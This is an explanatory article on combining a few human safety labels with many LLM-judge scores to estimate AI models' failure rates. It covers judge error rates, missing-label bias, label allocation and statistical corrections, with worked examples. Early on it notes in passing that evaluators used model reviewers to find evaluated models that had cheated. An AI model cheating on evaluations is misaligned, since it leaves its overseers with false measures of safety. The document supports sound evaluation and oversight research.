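# Combining a few human safety labels with many cheap model judgements: which proxies can be trusted

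## What is missing when a model judge replaces a person

A safety evaluation measures how often a language model does something it should not do, such as giving working instructions for a weapon. Evaluators send the model a set of prompts and decide whether each response counts as a failure. A long answer about chemistry or computer intrusion takes time to read, often an expert's time, and evaluators now collect far more responses than people can read. So a second language model, called the judge, does much of the reading. This arrangement is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge" or "autograding".

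In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) call expert human graders the gold standard. They also found that a model working from a single scoring rubric matched or beat nonexpert people in several cases, at less than a thousandth of the cost. The human comparison was a small pilot on essays and biology questions, so it may not carry over to safety labels. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used language models as reviewers when it searched its evaluations for models that had cheated, because reading every transcript by hand was infeasible. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) describes thousands of harmful queries in several languages, with another model grading whether Grok refused them.

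### The blank column

The results can be laid out in a table with one row per response. Every row holds the prompt, the response and the judge's verdict, but only a few hundred also hold a person's verdict. Statisticians have worked on tables with missing entries like these for decades, mostly in medicine and survey research. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat evaluation with a model judge as a missing-data problem of this kind.

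The human label, *Y*, is 1 if people label the response a safety failure and 0 if they do not. The judge score, *S*, is 1 if the judge flags the response and 0 if not. (Judges can also return a grade or a probability, but most of the ideas can be explained with the yes-or-no case.) Responses with both *Y* and *S* make up the labelled sample, and responses with only *S* make up the unlabelled sample. *S* is a proxy for *Y*, a cheap measurement that stands in for an expensive one. Researchers in medicine and economics call it a surrogate.

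Treating *Y* as the truth is a convention, since people disagree too. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026), two raters sorted 240 responses into safe, ambiguous and harmful. They agreed on 193 and had to reconcile the other 47. Most of the statistical work assumes that a procedure like this has already settled the label, and aims to estimate what it would have produced on the rows nobody read.

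Evaluators most often want the failure rate, θ, which is the share of responses to a stated set of prompts that people would label as failures. The set has to be stated because the rate can vary widely with the prompts. In the experiments of Park and colleagues, one automatic judge scored the same Mistral model as failing on 5% of harmful requests under one kind of attack and on 80% under another. Other evaluators want the difference between two failure rates, such as a new model's and the old one's, or only a ranking of several models. A judge can be bad for one of these purposes and good for another. If it overstated every model's failure rate by three percentage points, the failure rates would be wrong but the differences and rankings would be correct.

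### How judges err

A judge can err by flagging a safe response or by passing an unsafe one. A table in *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how to count both kinds of error. The paper presents a defence that makes models refuse harmful spoken questions, and uses a model judge to score the results. To check the judge, annotators labelled 500 responses without knowing which model had produced them, whether the defence was on, or what the judge had decided.

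| | Judge passed it | Judge flagged it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People labelled it safe | 271 | 43 | 314 |
| People labelled it unsafe | 3 | 183 | 186 |

The judge flagged 183 of 186 true failures, a sensitivity of 98.4%, and passed 271 of 314 safe responses, a specificity of 86.3%. Lin and colleagues give the false-negative rate as 3 in 500, but the term ordinarily means the share of failures missed, which is 3 in 186, or 1.6%, and still low. In all 43 false alarms, the model refused, then explained why the request was dangerous or suggested something legitimate. The judge apparently reacted to the topic.

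Youden's J puts the two rates into one number:

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

Here J is 0.984 + 0.863 − 1 = 0.85. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that flags a random share *f* of responses has a sensitivity of *f* and a specificity of 1 − *f*, so its J is 0 whatever the value of *f*. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) traces the index to Peirce in 1884 and Youden in 1950.

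Evaluators more often report plain agreement, which for this table is 454 of 500, or 90.8%. Agreement is a poor guide when failures are rare. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives a small example with 54 items, in which a judge agreed with the human author on safety risk 72.2% of the time. A judge that always returned the most common label would have scored 79.6%. The actual judge identified none of the 11 items that the author had labelled as risky, so its sensitivity was zero. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends J for choosing judges partly because J combines two rates, each measured within one class, and so does not change when failures become more or less common.

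People labelled 186 of the 500 responses unsafe. That 37.2% is an average over a mixture that Lin and colleagues chose, so it should not be read as the failure rate of any one model. They drew a stratified sample, meaning that they sampled from each of several groups by design: five models, each with and without the defence, plus one of the models under two further attacks. Failure rates can differ widely between such groups. On one benchmark, the judge put the failure rate of the undefended Qwen2-Audio at 51.6% and that of the defended version at 10.8%. The mixture affects sensitivity less, because sensitivity is calculated only from the unsafe row. Doubling the number of unsafe responses in the sample would be expected to double both the 183 and the 3, which would leave sensitivity unchanged.

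This holds only if the judge errs about equally often in every group. Otherwise the pooled sensitivity and specificity are also averages over the researchers' mixture of groups. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) think uniform reliability is rare in practice and let the judge's error rates vary with its confidence.

### Why 4% looks like 8%

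In an invented example, a judge has scored 20,000 responses from one model. Another 500 responses from the same model, to the same kind of prompts, have both a judge score and a human label. The true failure rate is 4%, though the evaluators do not know it. The judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, so its J is 0.75.

Of the 20,000 responses, 800 are failures, and the judge flags 640 of them. The other 19,200 are safe, and it flags 5% of those too, which is 960. That makes 1,600 flags, or 8%. In general,

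$$P(S=1) = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)\times(1-\text{specificity})$$

and here 0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.032 + 0.048 = 0.08. The judge reports twice the true rate, and three flags in five are false alarms. Yet it agrees with people on 94.4% of responses. (A judge that passed everything would agree on 96%.)

Safe responses outnumber failures 24 to 1, so a one-point change in the judge's specificity moves the reported failure rate by 0.96 percentage points, while a one-point change in sensitivity moves it by only 0.04. Shen and colleagues derive the same ratio for their own estimator and conclude that, when failures are rare, most of the error comes from using a wrong false-alarm rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low failure rates and understates high ones. For the invented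 judge, false alarms and missed failures cancel at a true failure rate of 20%, and the judge overstates any rate below that.

Collecting more judged responses does not fix this. With 20,000 of them, the 95% confidence interval around the judge's 8% runs from about 7.6% to 8.4%. With two million, it would run from 7.96% to 8.04%. The interval narrows around 8%, which is the rate at which the judge flags responses rather than the true rate. The 500 human labels alone would give a wide interval, roughly 2.3% to 5.7%, but it would contain the true rate. Lee and colleagues point out that even after correcting for the judge's errors, an unlimited supply of judged responses removes only one source of uncertainty, and what remains depends on the human-labelled set.

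A judge with the same error rates on two models can still rank them correctly, but a small difference in those rates can reverse the order. Suppose a second model fails on 2% of the same prompts and the judge has the same error rates on it. The judge then reports 6.5% for the second model, compared with 8% for the first. The order is right, but the gap has shrunk from 2 points to 1.5, which is the true gap multiplied by J. If the judge's specificity on the second model were 93% instead of 95%, it would report about 8.5%, and the safer model would look worse.

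Judges do vary in this way. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents that keep a memory of earlier work, includes 855 pairs of responses labelled by both a person and a judge. Each pair has one response produced with memory and one without. The judge's specificity was 95% on the responses without memory and 83% on those with it. The human labels show failures rising from 83 without memory to 177 with it, or 11 percentage points, while the judge's labels show a rise from 114 to 287, or 20 points. The judge's labels gave the right direction but made the harm from memory look almost twice as large as it was. Fiedler documents a comparison in which even the direction was wrong.

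### Why the label is missing

Whether 500 items with human labels can represent 20,000 without them depends on how the 500 came to be labelled. Statisticians distinguish three cases, which have confusing names.

Labels are *missing completely at random* when the choice of which responses to label does not depend on the responses themselves. The evaluator picks 500 of the 20,500 responses at random and sends them to the annotators. Chen and colleagues use this set-up, with a random split that ignores both the human label and the judge score. The average failure rate in the labelled sample is then an unbiased estimate of the rate across all 20,500 responses.

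Labels are *missing at random* when the choice of which responses to label depends only on things recorded for every response, such as the judge score. This is a weaker condition than choosing responses purely at random. Suppose the evaluator wants people to see more failures, so they label 250 flagged responses and 250 passed ones, picked at random within each group. In the invented example, 40% of flagged responses and 0.87% of passed ones are true failures, so the annotators find about 102 failures in 500. The raw rate is 20%, five times too high. The evaluator can easily correct this by weighting each group's failure rate by its share of all responses. Flagged responses make up 8% of the total, so the corrected rate is 0.08 × 0.40 + 0.92 × 0.0087, or about 0.04.

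The judge's error rates need the same correction. Without it, the judge's sensitivity on those 500 labels would come out near 98% instead of 80%, because the annotators saw so few of the responses where the judge had missed something. The SARSteer table does not have this particular problem as long as SARSteer sampled responses at random within each group of models and defences, without regard to the judge's verdict.

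Kallus and Mao (2020), in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, give a version from addiction research. Asking people whether they smoke is cheap, and testing their saliva is expensive. A researcher who suspects that some self-declared non-smokers are lying can test more of them and correct for the extra testing, because everyone's answer is on record. This works only if every kind of case has some chance of being selected. If annotators read only the responses the judge flags, they never see the 160 failures among the 18,400 it passed, and reweighting cannot correct for the omission.

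In the third case, labels are missing for reasons that nobody recorded, or because of what the label would have been. Statisticians call this *missing not at random*. In the audit by Park and colleagues, for example, 108 of the 240 responses still counted as ambiguous after the two raters had reconciled their disagreements, and the comparison with yes-or-no judges left them out. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of the remaining 132, but that figure covers only clear cases. The judge's scores don't show which of the responses that no person read would have seemed ambiguous to people, so nobody can weight the clear cases to represent the others.

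In that audit, the share of harmful responses is 24% if ambiguous responses are counted as safe, 44% if they are dropped, and 69% if they are counted as harmful. None of these figures is a model's failure rate, because the audit deliberately included extra responses on which automatic judges disagreed. Labels can also go missing without anyone deciding to drop them, for instance when annotators may skip responses they find upsetting.

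An evaluator can guarantee either of the first two cases by controlling and recording who labels what. The evaluator generally can't rule out the third from the data alone, because the evidence would be in the missing values.

### Three layouts

So far the human labels and the judge scores have come from the same model, which is the easier case. Evaluators often have less complete data. *Data Integration in Causal Inference* (Shi, Pan and Miao, 2021) reviews how medical researchers combine datasets, in cases ranging from a small complete validation set alongside a large incomplete one to no subject having complete data. Judge data span a similar range.

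| Layout | In the invented example | What the estimate relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and scores together on the model of interest | 500 responses with both, 20,000 more with scores only, all from one model | Knowing how the 500 were chosen |
| Labels on one model, only scores on another | The 500 come from last year's model, the 20,000 from its successor | The judge relating to people's verdicts on the new model as it did on the old |
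| No record with both | People labelled one set of responses and judges scored a different set, or several judges scored everything and people labelled nothing | Assumptions about how the errors arise, for example that different judges err independently |

A developer faces the second layout when a new model is ready but the annotators have not started. The third is common with public data, where one group releases human labels and another releases scores, but the responses do not match. Each layout further down the table requires less labelling but more assumptions.

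### Supplement or replacement

Kallus and Mao distinguish two ways of using a proxy, which require different degrees of trust in it. A proxy can *supplement* the expensive measurement, when some real outcomes are also observed, or *replace* it, when the real outcome is never observed in the case at hand.

Replacing an outcome with a proxy has caused harm in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration approved three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign in heart patients. In later trials that measured deaths, the drugs increased them. Kallus and Mao cite an estimate of 50,000 excess deaths in the United States. Because the drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, more patients and more electrocardiograms would only have increased confidence in the wrong conclusion, much as two million judged responses do for the 8%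 figure.

Statisticians have proposed many conditions under which replacement would be safe. The best known is surrogacy, which requires that once the proxy is known, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome. In an evaluation, the treatment is which model wrote the response. Kallus and Mao consider such conditions very unlikely to hold in practice, and point out that surrogacy can fail even in a perfectly randomised trial if an unmeasured factor affects both the proxy and the outcome.

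If two patients have equally steady heartbeats but only one is on the drug, the treated patient probably has the sicker heart, because it needed the drug to become that steady. So among patients with the same proxy value, treatment still predicts death, even if the drug itself does no harm.

None of this is necessary when the judge supplements human labels instead of replacing them. In the invented example, the judge flags about 40 of the 500 labelled responses, while people find about 20 failures, so the judge's average error is about 4 percentage points. The judge flags 8% of the unlabelled responses, and subtracting the error gives 4%. A judge that flagged half of all responses at random would have a measured error of about 46 points, and the subtraction would again give about 4%, with much more noise. The randomly chosen human labels make the estimate right on average, and the judge's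 quality affects only its precision. Kallus and Mao find that the gain is largest when most outcomes are missing and the proxy predicts them well.

In the first layout, then, a poor judge only makes the estimate less precise. In the second, the old labels still help to describe the judge, but the judge replaces the human labeller for the new model. If the judge's errors change, they directly change the estimate without widening the confidence interval.

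## Choosing which responses people label

When the human labels and the judge scores are for responses from the same model, the evaluator can choose which responses people read. In the invented example, the 500 labels could go to random responses, to a chosen mix of flagged and passed responses, or only to responses the judge flagged. All three options cost the same. Random labelling estimates the failure rate with a standard error of 0.88 percentage points, and the best mix reduces this to 0.56. Labelling only flagged responses leaves the failure rate almost unknown.

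Survey statisticians call the general scheme two-phase sampling. In the first phase, the evaluator takes a cheap measurement of every item, which here means running the judge on all 20,500 responses. In the second phase, people label a subsample, which the evaluator can choose using anything learned in the first phase. Kallus and Mao note that the labels are then missing at random by design.

To undo the uneven selection, the evaluator weights each label by the inverse of its chance of being chosen. If response *i* had chance π<sub>i</sub> of going to the annotators, and there are *N* responses in all, the estimated failure rate is

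$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{labelled}} \frac{Y_i}{\pi_i}$$

A response with a 1 in 50 chance of being chosen for labelling counts as 50 responses, itself and 49 similar ones that nobody read. *TS-Neyman* (2026), a paper on adaptive sampling, credits the estimator that uses this weighting to Horvitz and Thompson (1952).

Weighting cannot make up for responses that had no chance of being labelled. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) therefore requires a positive chance of labelling wherever the evaluator intends to apply what they learned about the judge from the labels.

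### Labelling only what the judge flags

Most failures are among the flagged responses, so labelling only those finds more failures than labelling a random sample, but it leaves the failure rate among unflagged responses unmeasured. In the invented example, 500 labels on flagged responses would find about 200 failures, compared with 20 in a random sample. They would also give a fairly precise estimate of the share of flags that are correct, which is 40%. Since 8% of all responses are flagged, flagged responses contribute 3.2 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

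The labels give no information about the 92% of responses that passed. The failure rate could be anywhere from 3.2%, if all of those are safe, to 95.2%, if all of them are failures. More labels on flagged responses would not narrow that range.

The judge's error rates would be just as misleading. The judge flagged every response that the annotators saw, safe or not, so its apparent sensitivity is 100% and its apparent specificity is zero. Its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 3.4% to 100%.

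A few hundred labels on passed responses greatly reduce the uncertainty about how many failures the judge misses. Suppose annotators read 300 passed responses, picked at random, and find no failures. If passed responses failed at a rate *r*, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *r*)<sup>300</sup>, which drops below 5% once *r* is above 1%. So the evaluator can be 95% confident that passed responses fail at most 1% of the time and add at most 0.92 percentage points to the overall failure rate. That puts the overall rate between 3.2% and about 4.1%, ignoring the sampling error in the 3.2%, and the judge's sensitivity at 78% or more. (This is the rule of three, which says that no events in *n* trials gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n*.) For the invented judge, 300 passed responses would contain two or three failures on average, and would contain none only about 7% of the time.

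Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Patients who screen positive go on to a biopsy, but most others do not, so researchers learn the true disease status mainly for the positives. Ransohoff and Feinstein described this in 1978 as work-up bias. The usual source for the name and the correction is a 1983 paper in *Biometrics* by Begg and Greenes, who warned that leaving out unverified cases can seriously bias a test's apparent accuracy. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had verification bias that their authors had not recognised.

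The correction reweights by group, as an evaluator can do with flagged and passed responses. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, the share of diseased patients at each test result is unbiased when only the test result determined who was verified.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 had a biopsy and 50 of those had the disease. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 had a biopsy and 5 of those had the disease. Among patients who had biopsies, sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%, and specificity is 35/60, or 58%. The correction estimates that about 50 of the 400 patients with normal scans have the disease, instead of counting only the 5 found by biopsy. Sensitivity falls to 57% and specificity rises to 91%,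 so the uncorrected figures wrongly made the test look more sensitive than specific.

The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on those five patients. It would have been 77% if there had been two of them, and 87% if there had been one. Cronin and Vickers also examined a published study of a cervical cancer test. The study found no missed cases among the verified patients and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single missed case would have lowered that to 70%.

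### Splitting the labels between flagged and passed

An evaluator who labels some of each group still has to decide how many. Let *W* be a group's share of all responses, *S* the standard deviation of the human label within it, and *n* the number of labels it gets. With *f* for flagged and *p* for passed, the squared standard error of the estimated failure rate is

$$SE^2 = \frac{W_f^2 S_f^2}{n_f} + \frac{W_p^2 S_p^2}{n_p}$$

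Moving a label from the passed group to the flagged group helps as long as *W*²*S*²/*n*² is larger for the flagged group. At the best split, the two groups' values are equal, so each group should get labels in proportion to *W* × *S*. This is called Neyman allocation, after a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman.

For a yes-or-no label with failure rate *q*, the standard deviation is √(*q*(1 − *q*)). The failure rate is 40% for flagged responses and 0.87% for passed ones, so the standard deviations are 0.490 and 0.093. Multiplying these by each group's share of responses gives 0.08 × 0.490 = 0.039 and 0.92 × 0.093 = 0.085. The flagged group should therefore get about 31% of the labels, or 157, and the passed group the other 343.

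| Flagged labels | Passed labels | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw, judge ignored | | 0.88 |
| 40 | 460 | 0.74 |
| 157 | 343 | 0.56 |
| 250 | 250 | 0.59 |
| 400 | 100 | 0.88 |
| 450 | 50 | 1.22 |

An evaluator labelling at random would need about 1,240 labels to match the best split. The best split uses most of its labels on passed responses because there are so many of them, even though nearly all are safe, but a flagged response is still about five times as likely to be chosen as a passed one. Each labelled flagged response represents 10.4 responses, and each labelled passed response represents 55. If the annotators find 63 failures among the flagged responses and 3 among the passed ones, the estimated failure rate is (63 × 10.4 + 3 × 55) / 20,500, or 4.0%.

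The evaluator can't calculate the best split beforehand, because it depends on failure rates that have to be estimated from the labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes this point and uses Neyman allocation only as a theoretical benchmark. The evaluator can instead guess the rates from an earlier model, or label a small pilot batch first. *TS-Neyman* proposes revising the split as labels arrive. A rough guess is usually enough here, since an even split is only 0.03 points worse than the best one. Putting nearly all the labels into the flagged group is much worse.

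The saving is unusually large in this example because the judge concentrates the rare failures into a small group. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) considers a case where the judge's predictions explain 80% of the variation in ratings in one group and 10% in another. Allocating labels by group then saves up to 12.9% of the human budget, compared with sampling both groups at the same rate.

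Lee and colleagues split the labels by the human verdict instead. Their method uses labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, so they ask how many true failures and how many safe responses the labelled set should contain. They label a pilot of about ten of each to get a first estimate of the judge's error rates, then aim for

$$\frac{\text{safe}}{\text{failures}} \approx \left(\frac{1}{\hat p}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-\text{specificity}}{1-\text{sensitivity}}}$$

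where *p̂* is the share of responses the judge flags. (Their paper counts correct answers rather than failures, but the formula is the same.) In their simulations with 200 labels, this gave shorter confidence intervals than equal numbers of each.

For the invented judge, the formula gives 11.5 × 0.5 = 5.75 safe responses per failure, or 426 safe responses and 74 failures. But it assumes a nearly perfect judge and uses the judge's failure rate of 8% instead of the true rate of 4%. Minimising the full variance formula gives about 464 safe responses and 36 failures. Nobody knows which responses are failures until people have labelled them, so finding 74 by random sampling would take about 1,850 labels. The method therefore suits an evaluator who already has a stock of labelled failures.

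Landesberg and Narayan address the size of the labelled set, given what labels and judge scores cost. Part of the error in their estimate comes from learning how judge scores relate to labels, and shrinks with the number of labels, *m*. The rest comes from judging a limited number of responses, *n*. If a judge score costs *c<sub>S</sub>* and a label *c<sub>Y</sub>*, the best ratio is

$$\frac{m}{n} = \sqrt{\frac{c_S}{c_Y}\times\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{cal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{eval}}}}$$

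where the two σ² terms measure how noisy each part is. At this ratio, the labels' share of the budget equals their share of the variance, which gives the evaluator an easy check. Landesberg and Narayan applied it to their own experiment, with 1,000 prompts and 50 labels. The labels took about 44% of the budget but caused about 90% of the variance, so they had bought too few. The formula recommends labelling 17% of the responses instead of 5%.

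Those "labels" came from GPT-5, which cost only 16 times as much as the judge. If a label costs 1,000 times as much as a judge score, as a human label easily might, the same calculation gives about 2%, close to the 500 in 20,500 of the invented example.

### Using the judge's confidence

Many judges give a probability rather than a verdict, so the evaluator can choose more precisely which responses people label. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) collects human labels mostly where the model's predictions are uncertain and relies on the predictions elsewhere. Its confidence intervals remain valid because they account for the uneven selection. The 157/343 split applies the same idea more simply, since the invented judge's flags are right about half the time and its passes are almost always right.

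*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) finds that the gain from choosing which responses people label depends on how large the cheap rater's errors are, how much the expensive ratings vary, and how unevenly the errors are spread across responses. If the cheap rater is about equally wrong on every response, choosing helps little.

The approach works badly when the judge is confidently wrong. Suppose the invented judge gave passed responses a 0.01% chance of being failures, when the true figure is 0.87%. An evaluator who relied on that estimate would put 405 labels on flagged responses and 95 on passed ones. The standard error would be 0.90 points, slightly higher than with random labelling.

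Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, saw this happen with real data. They hid the labels in datasets that people had fully labelled, then tested how well different methods recovered the true average. Splitting labels according to the judge's stated uncertainty reduced the squared error for 13 of 19 question-answering systems, by almost half in the best case. In the worst case, it increased the error by 72%, because the judge had given one group of answers scores close to 1 and the method therefore cut that group's labels from 25 to 5, although people had accepted only 77% of those answers.

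Liu, Zou and colleagues got good results with a simpler design. They sorted responses into ten bins by judge score, labelled the same fraction of each bin, and averaged the human labels, weighting each bin by its size. On the preference datasets, where people chose between two responses, skipping the bins raised the squared error by 7% to 62%. With the bins, the best linear correction using the judge's scores reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%. They recommend this design as a starting point. It can't do much harm, because it labels the same fraction of every bin, however confident the judge is.

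Other researchers have tried to make active selection safer. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) estimates how good the uncertainty scores are and moves towards random sampling when they are poor. In the tests by Liu, Zou and colleagues, an adaptation of this method beat random sampling for 18 of the 19 systems, but beat the ten equal-fraction bins for only four. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), Ma and Candès also call active inference brittle when uncertainty estimates are noisy. Their method learns a smooth rule for turning a response's uncertainty into its chance of being labelled.

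A response with a very small chance of being labelled gets a very large weight if it is chosen, so it can distort the estimate. In the invented pool, a failure with one chance in 2,000 of being labelled would add almost 10 percentage points to the estimated failure rate if it was chosen. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, when they used a smaller model's uncertainty to choose test questions for a larger one. Weighting questions individually did worse than random sampling. Sorting the questions into five groups and dividing the labels between the groups reduced the squared error by up to 28%, and on average saved 22.9% of the labels needed for the same precision. They tested this on benchmarks with known answers, so the savings may be different for safety labels.

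The software library in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) accepts only uncertainty scores above zero, so that every response has some chance of getting a human label. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if the chance of asking a person shrinks towards zero as an evaluation goes on, the estimates stop improving at the usual rate, unless the model judge is perfect.

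### When failures are rare

The 20 or so failures in a random sample of 500 are enough for a rough estimate of the failure rate, but not of the judge's sensitivity. If the judge caught 16 of the 20, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from about 58% to 92%. At a failure rate of 0.4%, a sample of that size would contain two failures on average, and none about 13% of the time.

Standard confidence intervals are unreliable at these counts. The textbook formula adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error estimated from the sample. If the sample contains no failures, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The bootstrap, which resamples the data many times to see how much the estimate varies, has the same problem, because resampling 500 safe responses produces only safe responses. The rule of three gives a more sensible upper limit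 of 0.6%.

The stratified design can have this problem even when the overall failure rate is moderate. The 343 passed responses contain three failures on average, but about 5% of the time they contain none. The formula then puts the failure rate among passed responses at exactly zero, and typically gives an interval of 2.6% to 3.8%, which misses the true 4%. Using an exact binomial limit for the passed group avoids this. For the judge's error rates, Lee and colleagues instead add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to the counts behind each rate before calculating the interval, so that its width never shrinks to zero.

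Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's evalstats package reports no statistics below 15 items, and it applies the same minimum to human labels used to correct a judge. The cutoff is partly a matter of convenience. Arawjo says it is loosely based on simulations in which false positives were hardest to control at 15 items without losing the ability to detect real differences, and on earlier work showing that judge corrections do poorly with very few labels. Fifteen labels are far too few for rare failures, because at a 4% failure rate, a random sample of that size would contain no failures more than half the time.

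For much rarer failures, even thousands of labels may not be enough. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions an evaluation that found no cases of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 900. The paper's method makes the model fail more often, measures that higher failure rate, and uses it to estimate the original rate.

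It needs the model both before and after safety fine-tuning, the extra training meant to make failures rarer. The two versions give different probabilities to each possible next word (strictly, each token, which can be part of a word). Reversing that difference, and continuing past the original model, produces models that fail more often:

$$\log p_\alpha = \log p_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,(\log p_{\text{before}} - \log p_{\text{after}}) + \text{constant}$$

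Here α = −1 is the fine-tuned model, α = 0 is the original, and higher values give less safe models. Reichherzer and colleagues first generate unlabelled outputs at several values of α and measure how far each model has moved from the original. They use these distances to guess the range of α where the logarithm of the failure rate rises in a straight line. Then they label one batch of outputs at a single α in that range.

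In one of Reichherzer and colleagues' tests, the model has to compare two secret codes without leaking information through timing, so an ordinary equality check counts as a failure. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed, or about 12%. The same outputs give the slope of the line, which is the average rate at which the log-probability of each failing output changes with α. The researchers then extend the line back down to the original and fine-tuned models.

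They checked 41 such estimates against direct counts, some of which took hundreds of thousands of outputs. Thirty-seven of the estimates were within a factor of three of the count, for failure rates down to a few in 100,000. An error of that size would be large at a failure rate of 4%, but the estimate is useful when direct counting would find no failures. The tests covered only one model, Qwen3-8B, writing short code that a program could check. An evaluator relying on people would have to pay for about 1,000 human labels per batch and would need access to both models' word probabilities.

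Reichherzer and colleagues also tried weighting each failure in the batch by how likely the target model was to produce it, relative to the less safe model. This worked well when both models failed in the same ways. In one coding task, the weighted estimate was only about one-eightieth of the directly measured rate, because the less safe model had written none of the failing programs that the fine-tuned target model wrote, so the batch contained none to weight more heavily.

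## Correcting the judge's average with labels from the same model

The problem is easiest when the 500 labelled responses are a random sample from the same model that wrote the other 20,000. Several formulas combine the human labels with the judge scores. All of them estimate the right failure rate, but some are much more precise than others. On the invented example, two of the best-known formulas are less precise than using the 500 labels alone.

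Suppose the random draw is slightly unlucky and contains 50 flagged responses, where 40 would be typical.

| | Judge passed it | Judge flagged it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People labelled it safe | 446 | 30 | 476 |
| People labelled it a failure | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Total | 450 | 50 | 500 |

The human labels alone give an estimated failure rate of 4.8% (24 in 500), while the true rate is 4%. The evaluator can infer that the labelled sample probably contains more than its share of failures, because the judge flagged 10% of the labelled responses but only 8% of the other 20,000, and flagged responses fail much more often than passed ones. The formulas differ mainly in how much they lower the estimate to correct for this.

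Let *n* be the number of labelled responses and *N* the number of unlabelled ones. *Ȳ* is the share of labelled responses that people called failures, and *S̄*<sub>L</sub> and *S̄*<sub>U</sub> are the shares that the judge flagged in the labelled and unlabelled samples. *Ȳ* alone has variance θ(1 − θ)/*n*, which here is 0.0384/500, so a corrected estimate needs a standard error below 0.88 percentage points to improve on it.

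### Inverting the judge's error rates

The judge's flag rate depends on the failure rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. An evaluator who knows the flag rate and both error rates can solve for the failure rate:

$$\hat\theta_{RG} = \frac{\bar S_U - (1-\text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for model judges. With the true error rates, it gives (0.08 − 0.05)/0.75, or exactly 4%. But the evaluator has to estimate those rates from the labelled sample. In the table above, the judge caught 20 of 24 failures and passed 446 of 476 safe responses, so the estimated sensitivity is 83.3% and specificity is 93.7%. With these estimates, the formula gives 2.2%.

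The correction assumes that the judge has the same overall sensitivity and specificity in both samples. Choosing the labelled items at random guarantees this on average, even if the judge does better on some kinds of prompt than others, because both samples then contain the same mix. The correction also needs Youden's J to be above zero, since the formula divides by J.

The variance has three parts, one for the flag rate and one for each error rate. With *p* for the flag rate, and *n*<sub>0</sub> and *n*<sub>1</sub> for the numbers of safe responses and failures in the labelled sample,

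$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_{RG}) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{n_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{n_1}\right]$$

A typical sample has 480 safe responses and 20 failures. The three terms in the bracket are then 0.0000037, 0.0000912 and 0.0000128. Dividing their sum by 0.75² gives a variance of 0.000191, or a standard error of 1.38 percentage points. About 85% of the variance comes from estimating the specificity. Even with 480 safe responses, that estimate is accurate only to within about one percentage point, and a one-point error changes the estimated failure rate by 1.28 points.

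Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval with small-sample adjustments. For a typical sample from the invented example, the interval runs from 1.2% to 6.9%, compared with 2.3% to 5.7% using the human labels alone. They work out which combinations of failure rate, sensitivity and specificity make their estimate more precise than human labels, and the combination in this example does not.

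The formula does badly here because it uses the labels only to learn about the judge. People found 24 failures in 500 random responses, but the formula doesn't use that count as direct evidence of the failure rate. Ignoring the share of failures in the labelled sample helps when that share is wrong, for instance because someone collected failures on purpose, and it is why evaluators are tempted to reuse old error rates on a new model. When the sample is random, though, it discards useful information about the failure rate.

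### Subtracting the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity at all. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it under that name in *Science* in 2023. The evaluator takes the judge's flag rate on the unlabelled sample and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled one:

$$\hat\theta_{PPI} = \bar S_U - (\bar S_L - \bar Y)$$

In the unlucky sample, the judge flagged 10% and people found 4.8%, so the average error is 5.2 points. Subtracting that from 8% gives 2.8%.

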